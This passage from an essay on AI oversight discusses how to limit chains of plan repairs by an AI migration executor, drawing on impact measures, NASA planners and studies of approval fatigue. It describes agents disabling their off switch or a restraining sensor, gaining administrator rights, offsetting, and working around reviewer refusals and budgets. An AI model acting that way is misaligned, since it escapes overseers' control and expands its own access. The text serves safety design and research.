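This rule also limits how far selection among repairs can steer a chain. If the executor chooses from eight options each time, three repairs supply at most nine bits of selection, short of the 27 needed to specify the eight-step route. But the executor could combine several changes into one repair, or it might already know the route.

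Fresh approval can bring back the moving reference point. If the reviewer sees only the changes since the last review, the executor can make three more repairs, get them approved, and repeat this until little of the original plan is left. The reviewer should therefore see the current plan beside the one the company first approved.

### Running totals for access and resources

A cumulative budget limits the effects that matter most, which are the permissions and resources the executor gains. A program outside the executor records each one, including what each permission covers and when it ends. The total may not exceed what the approved plan provides, plus perhaps a small allowance. In the migration, this would stop the executor at step 12, because the approved plan gave the backup account no copying rights. It would also block the request for self-renewing access in the earlier example, because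 that access has no end date.

The method that Agrawal and colleagues proposed for reserving Perseverance's energy, in the workshop papers that Roberts and colleagues edited, includes a running total. It starts from the energy that would be left over at handover if every activity used its shortest version. The scheduler may choose a longer version only if

(energy for the longer version) − (energy for the shortest version) ≤ energy left over

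After each such choice, the scheduler subtracts the extra energy from the amount left over. Suppose there is enough for 300 extra seconds of photography. If the scheduler takes a 400-second set of photographs instead of a 100-second one, it uses up all the extra energy, and the next activity with a choice must use its shortest version. If the scheduler only limited each choice separately, several choices could each stay within the limit and still drain the battery together.

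Access, unlike energy, has no natural unit. Permission to edit a scheduled script may look minor, but if the script runs with administrator rights, whoever edits it can do almost anything an administrator can. The record must therefore reflect what each permission makes possible, which requires detailed knowledge of the company's systems. A budget based on incomplete knowledge may miss a dangerous permission, while a very cautious one will stop many harmless repairs.

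### Erasing memory between repairs

The executor can also begin each repair without its notes from earlier ones, so that instructions or estimates in those notes can't guide later repairs.

The drawback is that the executor may repeat the same useless repair forever, as LRTA* does without its updates. An outside program could keep a list of failed repairs and block them, but that list would itself be a memory and could push the executor towards less familiar options. A short, human-readable list in a fixed format should steer the executor much less than free-form notes would.

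Erasing the executor's notes can fail because the plan itself can carry information from one repair to the next. At step 7, the executor could add an instruction to request the broadest access whenever a copy fails, and an executor with no other memory would read it at step 11. The system would have to check added instructions as carefully as actions. It also has to keep the distance budget, the number of repairs and the record of permissions, which all depend on past events. A program that the executor cannot alter has to store them.

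### The same choice in impact measures

Researchers who study side effects have to choose a reference point too. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

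Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is the baseline state used for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They compared three baselines in small grid worlds:

| Baseline | What it represents | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent acted | It penalises changes that the agent did not cause |
| Inaction from the start | The world if the agent had never acted | It can reward the agent for undoing its own useful work |
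| Inaction from the latest step | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Without a forecast, it misses harm that comes later |

In one of their worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for options lost relative to a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

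Another world has a vase that will fall off the belt and break unless the agent rescues it. When the baseline was inaction from the start, the agent often rescued the vase, collected its reward, and then put the vase back on the belt. This matched the baseline, in which the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting. The agent did not do it with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with inaction only once, at the time the agent receives its reward.

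The stepwise baseline has the opposite weakness, because it can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the damage. To catch such delayed effects, the researchers compare two forecasts of what would happen if the agent now did nothing, one with its last action and one without it. *Low impact agency* (2023) objects that comparing these forecasts over a fixed period recreates offsetting within the period and still misses harm after it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a fixed cutoff by adding up all future differences and giving later ones less weight, but their method needs a model that predicts the results of inaction.

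Inaction from the start would be a poor baseline for a migration executor. Under that baseline, the batch would not be on the new server, so the executor might copy the batch, get credit for the step, and then delete the copy. The stepwise baseline would penalise the backup account's new rights only once, at step 12. Those rights would then be part of the baseline, so the executor would have no reason to remove them.

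*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes two criticisms that apply to this example. First, offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when an executor removes access it no longer needs. Second, doing nothing is not always safe, so neither inaction baseline is always a sensible standard. Krakovna and colleagues had already given the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on inaction would not discourage an agent from spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such a baseline is hard to define for every task.

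An approved plan solves much of that problem for an executor, because it describes the course that someone wanted. The batch belongs on the new server and the temporary account should be deleted, so the executor has no reason to move the batch back and good reason to delete the account. But the plan can't supply a complete baseline, because once step 7 has failed, someone still has to estimate what the rest of the world would have looked like if the step had succeeded.

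The choice of d matters as much as the baseline for power-seeking. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. It ignores any state that has become easier to reach, so gaining administrator rights would cost nothing. Attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), instead considers many arbitrary goals and averages the change in how well the agent could achieve each one:

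d(s, s′) = average over goals of |V(s′) − V(s)|

V is the best result the agent could achieve for a goal from a given state. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so gains count as much as losses, and new rights that would help with many goals bring a large penalty.

This difference showed up in a test where the agent could disable its off switch. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents using versions of either measure that counted only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that also counted gains left it alone. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the agent using attainable utility with a stepwise baseline passed all five tests, including this one and one for offsetting. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it failed only the offsetting test. The worlds in these experiments were tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge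 that their exact measure is impractical for anything much larger.

There is also no obvious value for β. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed strength of the attainable-utility penalty with one that adjusts during use, and gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. That guarantee would be useful to a company with thousands of small migrations, but it is less reassuring when one bad chain could expose every customer's records, because a low average rate still permits that chain.

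### Two planners that repair their own plans

For more than 20 years, NASA has let software repair plans without waiting for the ground. CASPER, a continuous planner from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, updates its plan with the latest information, predicts the effects, and repairs any conflicts it finds. *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2000) explains that each repair starts from the current plan. The reference point therefore moves with each repair, which an anchored budget would prevent. CASPER is not allowed to change activities that are about to begin, typically within several seconds.

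On Earth Observing One, a satellite that photographs the Earth, CASPER could move, add or remove activities and plan them in more or less detail. For example, if planned observations needed more storage than the satellite had, CASPER could move one to a later time (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*). It could also take on new goals. If software on the satellite found fresh lava in an image of Mount Etna, the software could request another image, and CASPER would fit it into the plan (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005, *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*). CASPER kept a rough plan for a week and planned in detail no more than a day ahead, mainly to save memory and computation.

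The limits on CASPER were fixed safety rules, which engineers built into several layers. For example, to keep an instrument from overheating, operators checked that every "on" command was followed by an "off" command. CASPER planned the two commands together, a separate program switched the instrument off if it stayed on too long, and the satellite's own fault protection could shut it down if everything else failed. CASPER also ran on the satellite's second processor, away from the main controls.

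CASPER deleted past activities from its plan to save memory, but it sent engineers a record of each repair that identified the conflict, the type of repair and the activity changed. Tran and colleagues write that engineers could use these records to reproduce the planner's behaviour on the ground if they could recreate its starting conditions. The records left out the options CASPER had rejected, because there could be arbitrarily many. An AI executor could likewise keep little memory of its own while giving its reviewers a full history of its repairs.

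The autonomy software met all its success criteria in May 2004 and completed a 100-hour run that September. Tech Briefs later reported that it had been flying for a decade.

Perseverance's planner has less freedom over what the rover does. It may change when activities start and when the rover sleeps or heats its equipment, and may run optional activities if there is enough energy. It can't change the times reserved for communication. Operators also set limits on battery charge and data, and the planner starts command sequences instead of performing activities itself.

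Operators can make one activity depend on the outcome of another. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), these dependencies keep a flexible plan from departing drastically from what operators specified. In one test, activity C required activity A to succeed. When the engineers made A fail, the planner dropped C but still carried out D, which required only that C had finished or was not in the schedule, and E, which required the same of D. In a migration, a similar rule could prevent the executor from deleting an original before it had verified the copy, an error that plan distance does not detect.

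The results have been good. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 Martian days, during which the rover drove 17.4 km. No fault had forced operators to return to the old system of fixed schedules. Gaines reports that in the first year, five incidents involved flaws in the planner's software and two led to the loss of an activity. All these figures come from people at the laboratory that built the planner.

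The planner ran 10,688 scheduling cycles in that time, or about 28 for each plan. Some cycles followed a failure, but others ran because the rover woke up or an activity finished early. Requiring fresh approval after three cycles would have made the planner almost useless. The software works because the ground team sends a new plan every day or two and engineers have decided in advance which changes are minor.

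Neither planner is much like an AI executor with access to a company's servers. Both select from activities that engineers have defined and tested, and no sequence of repairs would let a rover gain administrator rights. Their record supports strict limits on what repairs may change, but it is not evidence about systems that can write their own commands.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Most limits on a chain of repairs eventually make the executor stop and ask someone. Stopping causes delay, as when a migration stalls, and it can also do harm unless the executor is in a safe end state.

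Frequent approval requests also tire reviewers. Suppose a company runs 100 migrations with five failures each. If a person must approve every repair, reviewers get 500 requests. If the executor may make three repairs before it needs fresh approval, they get 100, one at the fourth repair of each migration. Reviewers would then have more time to compare each changed plan with the original.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of coding agents that damaged files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt did not make the effects clear. For example, one prompt was for permission to run a set-up script, which looked routine, but approval also allowed any code hidden in the script to run.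 These figures don't show how often people approve without reading, because they leave out every session in which nothing went wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A company that raised an executor's repair budget after 100 quick approvals might be loosening its limits because its reviewers were tired. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a person refuses permission. A refusal should therefore count against the chain's budget. Otherwise, the executor could keep trying repairs until it found one that didn't need permission.

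Improving approval requests may help more than adding more of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line. Letting users choose "always allow" reduces fatigue but quietly expands what the agent may do. Systems that ask only about risky actions are claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, though no product had adopted them. Approving a whole plan also reduces requests, but it leaves open how much the plan may change afterwards. A request for fresh approval could show the reviewer the original plan, the current one and the permissions the executor holds.

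### A short lookahead or strict limits on the chain

One possible design for the migration has a lookahead cap of 3 and a distance budget of 20. Another can look ahead to the end of the migration, but it has a distance budget of 4, must not gain standing access, and must meet the milestone after step 10.

The short-sighted executor makes all five repairs and finishes at a distance of 9 without asking a reviewer. The far-sighted one foresees the trouble with compressed files at step 7, so it asks the storage owner for space. Its distance is then 2, and three of the later failures never happen. It still reaches the limit on accounts at step 12, where it has to hand the problem to a person because it isn't allowed to use the backup account.

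The short cap is useful because it can exclude dangerous repairs that nobody thought to forbid. A far-sighted executor can plan around the limits on the chain. It might save its distance budget for the one change that brings the most access, or gain temporary access just after a milestone. In Camera Dropbox, agents that looked further ahead were more likely to disable the sensor that was supposed to restrain them. A short cap makes this planning harder, and loose limits on the chain keep requests for approval rare.

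The case for strict limits on the chain is that an outside program can check them. It can compare two plans and list the permissions an executor holds, whatever kind of system the executor is. But nobody can reliably count how many steps ahead a language model has looked. Longer lookahead also has benefits. It avoids repairs that cause later failures and can give people more notice of a problem, much as the long-range score in Reeves's Magellan does.

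The short cap seems the better choice for an executor that searches explicitly through small commands, in a system where drift is easy to correct. For an executor built on a language model, strict limits on access and on departures from the approved plan are sounder, because they still apply if the model plans further ahead than its designers intended. A designer can also combine the cap with strict limits, as Perseverance's engineers did to some extent. The rover's scheduler does not look ahead when it places an activity, and it works within strict limits. An AI executor with both restrictions would hand back more problems, so the combination makes most sense where a wrong repair would do far more harm than a delay.
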